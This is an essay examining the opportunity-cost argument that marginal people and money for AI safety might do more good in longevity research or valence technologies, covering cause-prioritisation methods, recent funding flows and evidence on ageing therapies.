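# The opportunity cost of AI safety work compared with longevity research and valence technologies

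## What the opportunity cost argument claims

AI safety work consists of technical research, policy and related work meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Much of its early money and many of its people came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out where their donations and careers do the most good. Supporters usually justify AI safety work as a way to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Proponents of the opportunity cost argument accept that the work has some value, but claim that the next capable person or the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere. In one version of the argument, the better uses are research on ageing and technologies that change how experience feels.

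Longevity research tries to slow, stop or reverse biological ageing, whereas most medicine treats the diseases that ageing brings on, such as stroke or Alzheimer's. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, and valence technologies are drugs, brain stimulation, genetic changes, training methods and tools meant to change or measure it directly. The Qualia Research Institute, a small non-profit, works on valence technologies. It reports a method for calculating valence from brain scans and plans to develop neurotechnology to treat post-traumatic stress disorder.

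How either area compares with AI safety depends partly on moral views. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway matters. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people also counts, so preventing their existence can be a great loss. A suffering-focused view prioritizes reducing suffering over creating happiness or additional lives.

### Cost at the margin

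Economists use "opportunity cost" for the value of the best alternative use of a resource. Henderson's *Opportunity Cost* gives the example of someone who goes to the cinema instead of reading a book at home. The opportunity cost of the film is the price of the ticket plus the pleasure of the book. Similarly, the opportunity cost of a researcher's year in AI safety is whatever the best other use of that year would have produced, even if the AI safety work produced a great deal.

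Such comparisons concern marginal value, the good that one more person or dollar does, which can differ greatly from the average good done by everyone already at work. *Thinking at the Margin*, an introductory text for effective altruists, illustrates the difference with water and diamonds. Water keeps people alive, so its average value is enormous, but in a rich country another gallon is worth very little because there is already so much of it. Diamonds matter far less, but they are scarce, so one more is worth a lot. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin*, the standard view within effective altruism is that a person's contribution to an area equals their marginal impact, which is normally smaller than the average.

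Marginal impact depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, which presents a calculator for AI safety careers, points out that if an equally good candidate would have taken the same job, the person who took it contributed nothing, however important the work. Strictly, the calculation should also include the value of whatever the other candidate does instead. Cotton-Barratt (2014) argues in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* that without extra research, a discovery would generally still come, but later, so the value of the extra research is the benefit of having the result sooner.

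An invented example shows how the more important of two causes can be the worse use of the next person.

| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving what remains of the problem | 1,000,000 units | 100,000 units |
| People already at work | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of the problem that a doubling of the workforce would solve | 5% | 5% |
| Value of one more person | 5 units | 50 units |

Cause A matters ten times as much as cause B, but one more person enlarges its workforce by only 0.01 per cent, which solves 0.0005 per cent of the problem and adds 5 units. One more person in cause B enlarges the workforce by 1 per cent and adds 50 units. Suppose also that the 10,000 people in cause A have so far achieved 600,000 units, or 60 each. Anyone who used that average to predict the next recruit's contribution would expect 60 units, twelve times the correct figure, and would choose cause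 A by mistake.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists call the comparison of whole problems "cause prioritisation", and the table above is a small instance of their usual method. Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grantmaking project that later became Open Philanthropy, according to an EA Forum entry on its history. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted. The good done by an extra person (or dollar) is the product of three ratios:

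$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}} \times \frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}} \times \frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The first ratio, scale (or importance), is how much better the world would be for each part of the problem solved. The second, tractability, is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. The third, neglectedness, is the proportional increase in effort that one more person represents, which is large where few people work and tiny where many do. When the ratios are multiplied, the intermediate units cancel. Causes A and B have the same tractability, but B has a tenth of A's scale and a hundred times its neglectedness.

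Real inputs are much rougher than this. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and treats a total difference of three points or fewer as a close call. Three points is a factor of about thirty, so even a large apparent advantage may not show which problem ranks higher. The organisation uses ageing as one example. Ageing accounts in some way for almost two thirds of global ill health, and very few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it very hard to solve, which is partly why so few work on it.

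Difficulty of that kind may count for less than it seems to. Cotton-Barratt started from a research problem that nobody knows how hard it is to solve, and asked what an extra dollar today is worth if it brings the solution forward. Under simplifying assumptions, among them that other funders do not react and that funding grows at a steady rate, he arrived at roughly

$$\frac{p\,B}{R\,\ln(y/z)}$$

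where $B$ is the yearly benefit of a solution, $R$ is current yearly spending, $z$ is total spending so far, and $p$ is the probability of success by the time the total reaches $y$. Here $B$ is scale, $1/R$ is neglectedness, and the rest is tractability. For nuclear fusion he put in a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far. The result is about $22 of benefit for each dollar. If success instead took ten thousand times as much spending, at the same odds, the figure would only halve, because the amount of work still needed enters through a logarithm. A problem that is probably impossible, or certain to stay out of reach for a long time, gets no such relief.

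*ITN 201*, a critical guide to estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, warns against using a broad definition of a problem to measure its scale and a narrow one to measure its neglectedness. This mistake is easy to make with ageing, where an estimate might count all the benefits of ending ageing but only the work of specialised institutes. 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research. Estimates for AI safety can overstate scale, since *ITN 201* doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. The calculation should include only the part of the risk that the work can remove.

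A more basic objection is that marginal reasoning assumes benefits vary continuously with the size of an effort. Côté and Steuwer (2023), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that in many contexts they do not. A clinical trial with half the patients it needs, for example, may yield nothing usable. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* makes the related point that someone who thinks AI safety could succeed only with a large, well-organised concentration of talent has no reason to accept a smooth curve of diminishing returns. Where benefits come in lumps like this, it makes sense to compare whole teams or programmes.

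### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI safety draws people and money that could otherwise serve longevity research or valence technologies.
2. An extra person or dollar does great good in those areas.
3. An extra person or dollar does less good in AI safety than it would do there.
4. Advanced AI will not make the other work redundant.

The argument's conclusion is that at least some of the people and money now going into AI safety should go to longevity research or valence technologies instead. This applies only to additional people and money, so it is compatible with thinking that the first thousand people in AI safety were the best investment altruists ever made. It also doesn't determine how large the shift should be, since each researcher who moves from AI safety to ageing makes the next one in AI safety more valuable and the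 next one in ageing less valuable.

The opportunity cost is real only if Premise 1 holds. If a machine-learning engineer in AI safety would otherwise have built advertising software, ageing research has lost nobody, however valuable it is. The cost also depends on skills. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer, so a move that is right for a cell biologist can be a waste for a specialist in neural networks. Money is easier to move between fields than people are.

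The comparison depends on premises 2 and 3, and most supporters of AI safety would reject premise 3. *Longtermists should work on AI*, written for people who give great weight to the far future, accepts that returns diminish but holds that AI work is valuable enough to stay well ahead of the second-best cause. Others apply marginal reasoning and still recommend work related to AI. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill urges effective altruists to expand well beyond traditional AI safety, but into neglected questions that AI raises, such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of human power. Showing that a field has become crowded is therefore not enough to establish where the next person should go.

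Premise 4 rules out an objection to premise 2. If advanced AI would cure ageing in fifteen years with or without today's laboratory work, that work would, by Cotton-Barratt's method, be worth only the years by which it brought the cure forward, and perhaps nothing.

### Other arguments against AI safety work

The opportunity cost argument is one of many reasons people give for not working on AI safety. The *List of arguments against working on AI safety* on Issa Rice's wiki gives more than a dozen. One, safety by default, is that AI will turn out more or less aligned with human interests without special effort, much as engineers build bridges that stand because nobody wants a bridge that falls. Rice treats doubt about powerful AI as a special case of this argument, because there is no problem to solve if nobody can build a machine as capable as a human. Both arguments imply that AI safety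 work is close to pointless, regardless of what else the people doing it could have done.

The crowded-field argument is more closely related to the opportunity cost argument. It holds that enough people already work on AI safety, or that the field has enough momentum to manage without one more person. This supports premise 3, but it doesn't compare AI safety with any alternative, so someone could accept it and choose leisure over longevity research or valence technologies. The opportunity cost argument could also succeed in an uncrowded field, if the alternative were good enough.

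Rice observes that every item on the list agrees, in a sense, with the opportunity cost argument, because anyone who denies that AI safety is the top priority must think something else ranks higher. But if the reason is that AI poses no danger, opportunity cost adds nothing, and the argument becomes the same as safety by default. It stays distinct only for someone who grants AI safety at least some importance and still thinks another use of the effort is better. This makes the case for longevity or valence harder to make, because its defenders have to compare two things of value rather than just show that AI risk is exaggerated.

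Rice considers opportunity cost the only argument on the list that is "not totally weak", and accepts it in a limited form. Rice thinks some higher-priority cause plausibly exists, but has no particular one in mind. The candidates mentioned are other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics, spreading good values, and an undiscovered "Cause X". An argument that names ageing and valence is bolder, because it depends on particular figures and prospects that may prove disappointing. It is also more useful to someone choosing a career, who cannot work on an undiscovered cause.

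*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) classifies such arguments less sympathetically, grouping several objections to concern about AI under the heading "Something Else Takes Priority". The other priorities it discusses include algorithmic bias, war, climate change and pandemics. It replies that society need not choose between AI safety and these problems, and that safe superintelligence might help to solve them too. A society can fund both, but a researcher can give a particular year to only one, so the first reply does not answer the marginal question of where that year should go. The second reply bears directly on premise 4.

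### Vinding's critique of 2018

In 2018, Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes on reducing suffering, gave an early, detailed statement of the worry in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He was responding, paragraph by paragraph, to an essay in which Lukas Gloor argued that altruists, including those mainly concerned with suffering, can expect to have their largest positive impact by focusing on AI. Vinding found the essay's main argument implausible and doubted that altruists had considered the opportunity cost carefully enough. He thought nobody should be very confident of having found the best way to reduce suffering, and he called for more basic research into what to prioritise.

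Vinding devoted most of his pages to the first answer. He held that Gloor's essay switches between two meanings of "intelligence", cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals in general. The second depends on mines, power plants, transport and many other tools, which cleverer software cannot speed up very much. He therefore thought it highly unlikely that a single system would outgrow the rest of civilisation and determine the future according to its own goals. In Rice's terms, this argument is closer to safety by default than to opportunity cost. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Vinding listed meaningful conversation and fast learning from a few examples among the things computers could not do, and current systems do both.

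Vinding closed with a calculation that breaks the case for putting AI first into eight steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps hold. With probabilities between 0.93 and 0.99, which he used to represent Gloor's confidence, the product is about 0.77. With his own figures, it is about 0.00000004. A reader who gave each step 0.75 would get 0.1, and one who gave each step 0.5 would get 0.004. Vinding offered the numbers only as illustrations, and concluded that even someone whose views were much closer to Gloor's than to his should doubt that these AI scenarios deserve to dominate all others.

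Multiplying the probabilities is sound if the case needs all eight steps, but it weakens the case much less if some steps have substitutes. Priority also depends on the stakes. A one-in-ten chance of an outcome that settles the whole future could still outrank anything else, unless the alternatives also have very high stakes or are much easier to influence. Vinding recognised this, and argued that a future in which humans colonise space could contain as much suffering as one in which a rogue AI does. His critique becomes an opportunity cost argument by Rice's test because he was willing to give Gloor's scenarios "some priority, even significant priority", but objected to ranking them above everything else. His preferred alternatives, which did not include longevity research or valence technologies, were research on priorities, greater concern for suffering, and moral consideration for neglected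 beings. He expected these to do good in many possible futures.

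## Whether AI safety takes people and money from the other areas

Premise 1 claims both that altruists have turned towards AI and that longevity research or valence technologies lost people or money as a result. Funders' own figures support the first claim well. The second is much harder to establish, because a growing movement can put more into AI without putting less into anything else.

### How the money has moved

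Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest altruistic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, so a dollar it gives to AI safety could in principle have gone to another cause.

The table's sums for AI safety and biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The organisation's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), gave the 2025 total in *2025 Letter from the CEO* and reported that giving grew by more than 50 per cent that year. The 2024 total and the shares are rough calculations from those figures.

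| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million in part of the year |
| All causes | about $670 million | over $1 billion | not yet reported |
| AI share | about a quarter | about a third | |

The AI share for 2025 may be a little higher. *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest from August 2026, counts about $400 million of AI safety grants in 2025 in Coefficient Giving's public records. The share rose on either figure, but the money for everything else also rose, from roughly $500 million to at least $600 million, so the organisation did not pay for its AI programme by cutting its other giving.

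The same pattern has continued in 2026 on a larger scale. At the start of the year Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for the recommendations of GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective global health programmes. In July Coefficient Giving raised the sum to $1 billion, which its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) described as a one-off surge. GiveWell will therefore receive about as much from Coefficient Giving this year as AI safety will. GiveWell made $418 million in grants from all donors in 2025 and expected the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Four months after the July increase, Otis Reid (2026) announced another $3.5 billion from Coefficient Giving for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments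 to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

Coefficient Giving's reason for both increases is that it expects a wave of new philanthropy, much of it from fortunes made in AI, and wants organisations to be big enough to use the money. It has also pledged some of the proceeds of its AI investments to mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

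None of this helps ageing or valence directly, since a funder can treble its support for malaria nets and still fund neither. But the figures rule out the simplest version of premise 1, in which a fixed amount of altruistic money moves from all other causes to AI. If ageing research is losing out at Coefficient Giving, it is losing out to malaria as well as AI. It could still gain, because *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (September 2026) says the organisation wants to find new areas that can absorb substantially more funding.

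### Careers and the argument over the movement's direction

The shift toward AI is sharper in careers and community life than in money. 80,000 Hours, which for years helped people compare causes, narrowed its focus to AI in 2025. Effective altruists argued that year over whether their movement was losing its soul. One of them described, in a partly fictionalised account, a retreat of about 25 people run by a former effective altruism group that had taken a neutral name. Almost all the sessions were about technical AI safety or AI policy, with token attention to biosecurity. Attendees were politely puzzled by a talk about earning money to donate it, once a central idea of the movement. The writer also thought that organisers had long measured their success mainly by how many people they moved into AI careers. If so, the change in 2025 was partly that they became more open about this priority.

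Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, took up the theme in *Effective altruism will be great again* (2026). He blamed two trends, the professionalisation of effective altruism and a growing consensus that work on transformative AI beats every other cause in expected value. Both sped up after the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main backers. Reardon complains that people now join AI safety as a profession without first asking what would do the most good, a question that any comparison with ageing or valence also requires. He does not object to AI safety work itself.

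The most useful testimony comes from a commenter on his essay who works outside AI. The commenter wrote that "funding for non-AI projects has dried up", and that conferences had become less useful because most attendees worked on AI and could rarely help with anything else. The main example was Forethought, a research organisation that once funded dozens of doctoral students from many fields to study how to use scarce resources well, and now concentrates on the transition to superintelligent AI.

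Another commenter replied that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, moved $25 million in 2022 and $140 million in 2024. The commenter added that the main effective altruist fund for animal welfare had raised over $10 million in a year and was aiming for $20 million, and that the careers site Probably Good had listed 148 jobs in four days, only 10 of them explicitly in AI safety. (The site caters to people who want advice on many causes, so its listings probably understate the pull of AI.) The first commenter then conceded having overstated the point, but maintained that individuals had far fewer grants, fellowships and awards to apply for than five years earlier.

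Both commenters can be right. Large charities with a track record can absorb a great deal of money while small experimental grants become scarcer, and new work on valence or on unfashionable theories of ageing would more often need the small grants. If the turn to AI safety has hurt either area, this is the most likely way. But neither commenter named an ageing or valence project that had failed to get money, and nearly all the examples on both sides concern poverty, animals, climate or research on priorities.

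### Ageing before the turn

Ageing received little from the movement even when AI took a much smaller share. In 2020 Matthew Barnett, a contributor to the EA Forum, searched Open Philanthropy's grants database by keyword and found about $7.7 million for ageing and $108.6 million, about 14 times as much, for criminal justice reform. The search method was rough and the figures are old, but they still matter for premise 1. Criminal justice reform, like work on ageing, mostly benefits people alive today, and AI safety cannot explain why Open Philanthropy preferred one to the other.

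Pablo Stafforini, another effective altruist, had an explanation that Barnett found convincing. Longevity research sounds strange enough to put off conventional donors, so its natural supporters are people willing to question common sense. But those people also tend to question whether only humans matter, or only humans alive now. One has to leave out animals and take a person-affecting view to conclude that ageing is the top priority, so the people most open to longevity research tend to move on to animal welfare or the far future.

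Stafforini's account partly supports premise 1, since most people who come to prioritise the far future now work on AI. But it also weakens the claim that AI safety is to blame. If every AI safety organisation closed, people who had left longevity research because animals or future generations matter more to them would probably move to factory farming or pandemics rather than back to ageing. They would return only if AI were the one far-future cause they found convincing. A reply to Barnett made a similar point about skills, noting that laboratory biologists and bioinformaticians who might have studied ageing could work on pandemic defences instead. Biosecurity is the main competitor for these researchers, and Coefficient Giving's spending on it has grown about fivefold since 2024.

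### Who could have worked on something else

The main objection to premise 1 is that the people and money in AI safety are not fungible, meaning they can't replace people and money in the other areas without loss. People's skills often don't transfer, and a donor who gives out of fear of AI might otherwise have given nothing.

Coefficient Giving's recent recruiting fits the objection. Through Project Tailwind, it is looking for founders of new AI safety organisations, and it considers staff at the leading AI companies especially promising. It also made an initial grant of $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few of these people would otherwise have gone into ageing research.

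Established ageing researchers are also unlikely to leave for AI safety, whatever the effective altruism movement recommends. The commenter who complained about funding added that many people outside AI accept that it is the most important issue of the time but will not retrain, because they already have doctorates, professional networks and jobs. Students who have not yet specialised are the easiest to redirect, and the same commenter thought that the average student who comes across effective altruism today should choose AI. The effect on ageing research would take years to appear, because a biology student who turns to machine learning in 2026 would not have been running a laboratory until the 2030s.

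The objection is weaker for machine learning than it used to be. In October 2026 Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, announced new partners for a project to build predictive models of cells. That work needs people who can train large models, and some of them could have worked on AI safety instead. Generalists can move even more easily, because someone who can start an organisation, manage it or choose its grants can help a valence project without being a neuroscientist, provided the project already has scientists.

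The funders also lack such people. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on expanding its AI and biosecurity work, and that these fields have more promising projects than people to carry them out. If so, another million dollars for AI safety takes little from ageing research, but ageing research may lose a lot when an able founder or grantmaker chooses AI safety instead. Premise 1 is therefore stronger for leadership than for money or technical labour.

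Donors also differ in how likely they were to fund other areas instead. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, directs most of its grants to reducing existential risk from AI, and nothing suggests that he would otherwise have put the same sums into ageing research. Tuna and Moskovitz already give to many causes, so it is easier to imagine their money going elsewhere. Even a slight diversion could matter. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are set to rise by about $650 million between 2025 and 2026. If, hypothetically, 2 per cent of that increase would otherwise have gone to ageing research, the field would lose $13 million in one year, well over the $7.7 million that Barnett found in the whole database. The true share is unknown and could be higher than 2 per cent or zero.

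### Flows in the other direction

People who care about longevity have their own reasons to turn to AI. In 2025 Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for his costly efforts to slow his own ageing, urged longevity enthusiasts to focus on AI. His appeal is not evidence that anyone did. If many had, ageing research would have suffered a real loss, but the cause would have been a judgement within the longevity movement that AI matters more for staying alive.

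Money from AI has begun to fund medicine. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of the company behind ChatGPT, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, the safety of AI models and the protection of children. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion within a year across these and two smaller programmes. More than $100 million has gone to Alzheimer's research, according to *Altman, Zuckerberg e Bezos* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame, and Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced a further $125 million for open life-science datasets in *Public Data for Health*. These two sums together roughly match the $250 million that *ai safety funder bulletin* expects the foundation to give to AI safety in 2026.

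The foundation may be the clearest case of direct competition between the two areas, since disease research and AI resilience share one commitment, though it is far from running out of money. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away only $41 million that year. Its giving has since sped up. TMTPost, a Chinese technology outlet, reported on 4 December 2026 that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. Jacob Trefethen, who runs its disease programme, came from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million of grants to science and health.

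Other sums are less certain. The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the pledge at $112 billion at the price of the company's stock-market debut. Tatiana Sataua's (2026) *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* used an earlier private price, and noted that the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody yet knows which causes they will choose. The charities that KSL describes as hoping for some of the money work on poverty and wild animals.

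The $1.8 billion figure usually given for Biohub's project includes more than $500 million of earlier federal spending on existing datasets, according to CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*. Biohub put in $500 million, and Meta, Google DeepMind and the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs are adding a combined $300 million.

Most of this is ordinary medicine, aimed at particular diseases or at biology in general. It helps longevity research to the extent that ageing research draws on general biomedical science, which 80,000 Hours thinks it mostly does. Some technology money goes to ageing itself. Exame reports that Sam Altman invested about $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a longevity company, which is more than twenty times the ageing grants in Barnett's search. None of the programmes described here is aimed at valence technologies, so losing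 an altruistic donor probably matters more for valence technologies than for longevity research.

These flows do not refute premise 1. The money comes from building AI, and most of it would exist even if nobody had ever worked on AI safety, so it is not a benefit of that work. But losing a dollar that AI safety may have drawn away from disease research matters less now that others are supplying many more.

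### What would show displacement

A direct test would find out what people in AI safety would have done otherwise. Training programmes could follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and compare them with those who narrowly got one. If 3 per cent of the near misses went into ageing research and almost none of those accepted did, the programme would be taking about three ageing researchers for every hundred places. Ageing laboratories could record why students leave and where they go. 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AI, so it could compare the choices of people it advised before and after that decision. All of these studies would need to follow careers for several years, because a student's first job is a poor guide to where they end up.

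The best evidence on whether AI safety takes money from the other areas would be the applications a funder turned down. Coefficient Giving could document a loss by showing that a valence or ageing project fell just below its bar for funding and that AI spending had raised that bar. Comparing individual donors' gifts over time would also help, although a donor who drops ageing for AI may simply have changed their mind about ageing. No study of either kind appears to exist. Funders publish what they gave, and community surveys record which causes people favour, but neither source shows what the money would otherwise have funded or what people would otherwise have worked on.

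## The case for longevity research

If AI safety has drawn people away from ageing research, the size of the loss depends on what they would have achieved there. Premise 2 is that they would have achieved a great deal. Few people dispute how large a problem ageing is, but estimates of how much one more person or dollar would speed up progress, and of how much money the field already has, can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

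### One process behind many diseases

Ageing kills about 100,000 people a day through the diseases and frailty it brings on, and doctors mostly treat those diseases one at a time. In Science|Business' *Anti-ageing therapies* (2025), Lynne Cox, who studies ageing at Oxford, gives the example of a patient who has a successful heart bypass, goes home and then develops dementia. The public health professor S. Jay Olshansky and several other researchers estimate that a complete cure for cancer would add only two to three years to lifespans in rich countries. The gain is so small because, by the age at which people usually get cancer, too much else in the body is starting to fail.

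Many ageing researchers therefore favour the geroscience hypothesis. Weinkove (2025), in *Biology of Ageing Research in the UK*, explains that drugs acting on the underlying mechanisms of ageing could, on this hypothesis, delay many diseases at once, so developing them would do more good than similar efforts against single diseases. Health statistics are consistent with this. Maastricht University's *Why the more we tackle ageing, the more it matters* describes a statistical grouping of diseases by the stage of life at which they do most harm, and the burden of one of the four groups rises continuously with age. However, diseases whose burdens rise together with age do not necessarily share a mechanism that a drug could target.

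Better evidence comes from animals. Naked mole rats stay healthy ten times longer than most other rodents, and an isolated population of opossums with few predators evolved slower ageing within a few thousand years. Kuruc and Manley use such cases in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging* to argue against the common assumption that nobody can change the rate of ageing. They add that rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, has lengthened healthy life in every animal model tested, by 25 per cent in mice.

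Humans already repair their cells far better than mice do, so a drug that helps a mouse may do less for a person. Biologists have identified twelve "hallmarks" of ageing, such as chronic inflammation and the wearing down of the caps on chromosomes, but they don't know how much each hallmark contributes to ageing or how the hallmarks interact. In a survey of specialists that Kuruc and Manley cite, fewer than half agreed moderately or strongly that the field understands the basic mechanisms of ageing relatively well. Kuruc and Manley compare the field with the study of infectious disease in the mid-nineteenth century, when nobody could know how much research would achieve. The comparison fairly answers anyone who treats uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, though research on infectious disease turned out unusually well.

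### Approaches and human trials

Researchers are pursuing several approaches, and none has yet slowed ageing in people. The cheapest is to test drugs that doctors already prescribe. TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), a proposed large trial, would measure whether the diabetes drug metformin delays any of several age-related diseases. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted the design, although it does not recognise ageing as a condition for a drug to treat. Nir Barzilai, who leads the project, told Science|Business in 2025 that it needed about $8 million a year for four to five years, and that a foundation would pay only a third. Rapamycin is in a trial against Alzheimer's disease, and researchers in Cologne combined it with a cancer drug to lengthen the lives of mice by 30 per cent.

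Senolytics are drugs that clear senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but remain in the body and can cause harm. In 2019 these drugs looked like one of the most advanced approaches. In 2025 an investor told Weinkove that failed trials of senolytics, and of drugs related to rapamycin, had set the field back.

The main news of 2026 is in cellular reprogramming, which tries to make an old cell behave like a young one by changing which genes are active without altering the DNA. In June, Ledford (2026) reported in *World-first* that a trial had treated its first participant. The therapy, ER-100, uses a disabled virus to carry three genes into nerve cells in the eye, and patients take an antibiotic for eight weeks to switch the genes on. If the genes stay active too long, cells can lose their identity and may become cancerous. According to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells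 young again in landmark human trial*, the developers left out a fourth gene because of its links to cancer, and chose the eye because any harm should stay there. They plan to treat about 18 people.

The developer, Life Biosciences (2026), published results in October for the first three patients in the trial, all of whom have glaucoma. None had a serious adverse event in 56 days. In two of them, at least 28 per cent of the points in the visual field improved by more than 4 decibels. Park (2026) was right to include "may" in the title *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, because the trial has no comparison group and people can get better at visual field tests with practice. The results justify trying a higher dose, which the trial is now doing, but they provide no evidence about ageing in the rest of the body.

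All these approaches need a way to measure ageing. If people start taking a drug at 50, the diseases it should prevent may not appear for thirty years, so researchers are looking for biomarkers, measurements that change quickly and predict later health. Ageing clocks, which estimate biological age from molecules in the body, are a leading candidate. In 2026 six protein clocks gave younger readings in a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, cautions that researchers still have to separate slower ageing from the effect of treating the lungs. Perera (2026), in *The Counterfeit Clock*, describes a late-stage Alzheimer's programme in which markers improved but patients did not.

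### The escape velocity estimate

The largest estimates of the value of ageing research depend on longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds more than one year to remaining life expectancy each year. A 70-year-old with fifteen years left would still have at least fifteen left at 71. If progress continued at that pace, ageing would eventually no longer kill anyone.

Ascani (2019), in *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1*, worked out what it would be worth to reach that point sooner. Since a donor only brings the defeat of ageing forward, the people who benefit are those who would have died in the interval. The gain is therefore

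$$36.5\text{ million deaths a year} \times 1{,}000\text{ QALYs per person} \times \text{years hastened}$$

The first number is 100,000 deaths a day over a year. For the second, Ascani assumed that without ageing everyone would face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, roughly that of a person in their twenties. Life expectancy is then the sum of the chances of surviving each future year:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{k} = 999$$

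Bringing longevity escape velocity forward by a year would thus save 36.5 million people and gain 36.5 billion QALYs, or 100 million QALYs for each day.

How quickly the therapies spread does not change this result. Suppose they reach 25% of the population in the first year, 50% in the second, 80% in the third and everyone in the fourth. If the rollout starts a year earlier, the share of people with access rises by 25 percentage points in the first year, 25 in the second, 30 in the third and 20 in the fourth. These gains add up to one full year of deaths, the same as if everyone had received the therapies at once.

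The figure of 1,000 QALYs matters much more. The table shows what happens to Ascani's total when one or two assumptions change.

| Assumption | QALYs per person | QALYs per year hastened |
|---|---|---|
| Ascani's original figures | 1,000 | 36.5 billion |
| The yearly risk of death is 1 in 100 | 99 | 3.6 billion |
| The chance of ever reaching escape velocity is 1 in 10 | 100 | 3.7 billion |
| Each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 32 | 1.2 billion |
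| Both the 1-in-10 chance and the 3% discount apply | 3 | 0.12 billion |

The benefit is enormous even in the last row, so the case still holds if people who defeat ageing live for less than a thousand years. It depends far more on how much sooner the research brings escape velocity, which Ascani did not estimate. On the original figures, a QALY costs 10 cents if $10 million brings escape velocity forward by a day and about $8,600 if it does so by a second, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these cases.

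Ascani points out that the value of hastening escape velocity does not depend on its date, so people who expect it in 2050 and people who expect it in 2200 should agree on that value. But a longer wait leaves more time for a catastrophe to wipe out the gains, or for another technology, such as advanced AI, to make today's project irrelevant. Ascani accepts that both would reduce the number of years by which research hastens escape velocity.

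A commenter raised two further problems. First, people do not usually value lifespan in proportion to its length. Many would rather live to 80 for certain than take a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of living to 10,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of dying at 20, though the gamble offers more than twelve times as many years on average. Second, escape velocity raises the value of saving anyone who might live to see it. If a child in Malawi has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, a bed net that saves the child's life gains about 100 QALYs on top of the usual benefit. The prospect of very long lives therefore strengthens the case for malaria nets and preventing global catastrophes as well as for ageing research. How ageing research compares with those causes also depends on whether existing people have priority over future ones, which Ascani took up in a sequel, *Aging research and population ethics*.

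### A life saved for 24 cents

Turchin, Milova and colleagues (2018), in *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause*, applied similar reasoning to the metformin trial. They assumed that radical life extension arrives in 2100, when the world has 10 billion people, and that metformin adds three years to the average life. The extra years would let 250 million more people survive until 2100. The trial would cost $60 million, so each life saved would cost 24 cents, compared with roughly $1,500 for bed nets.

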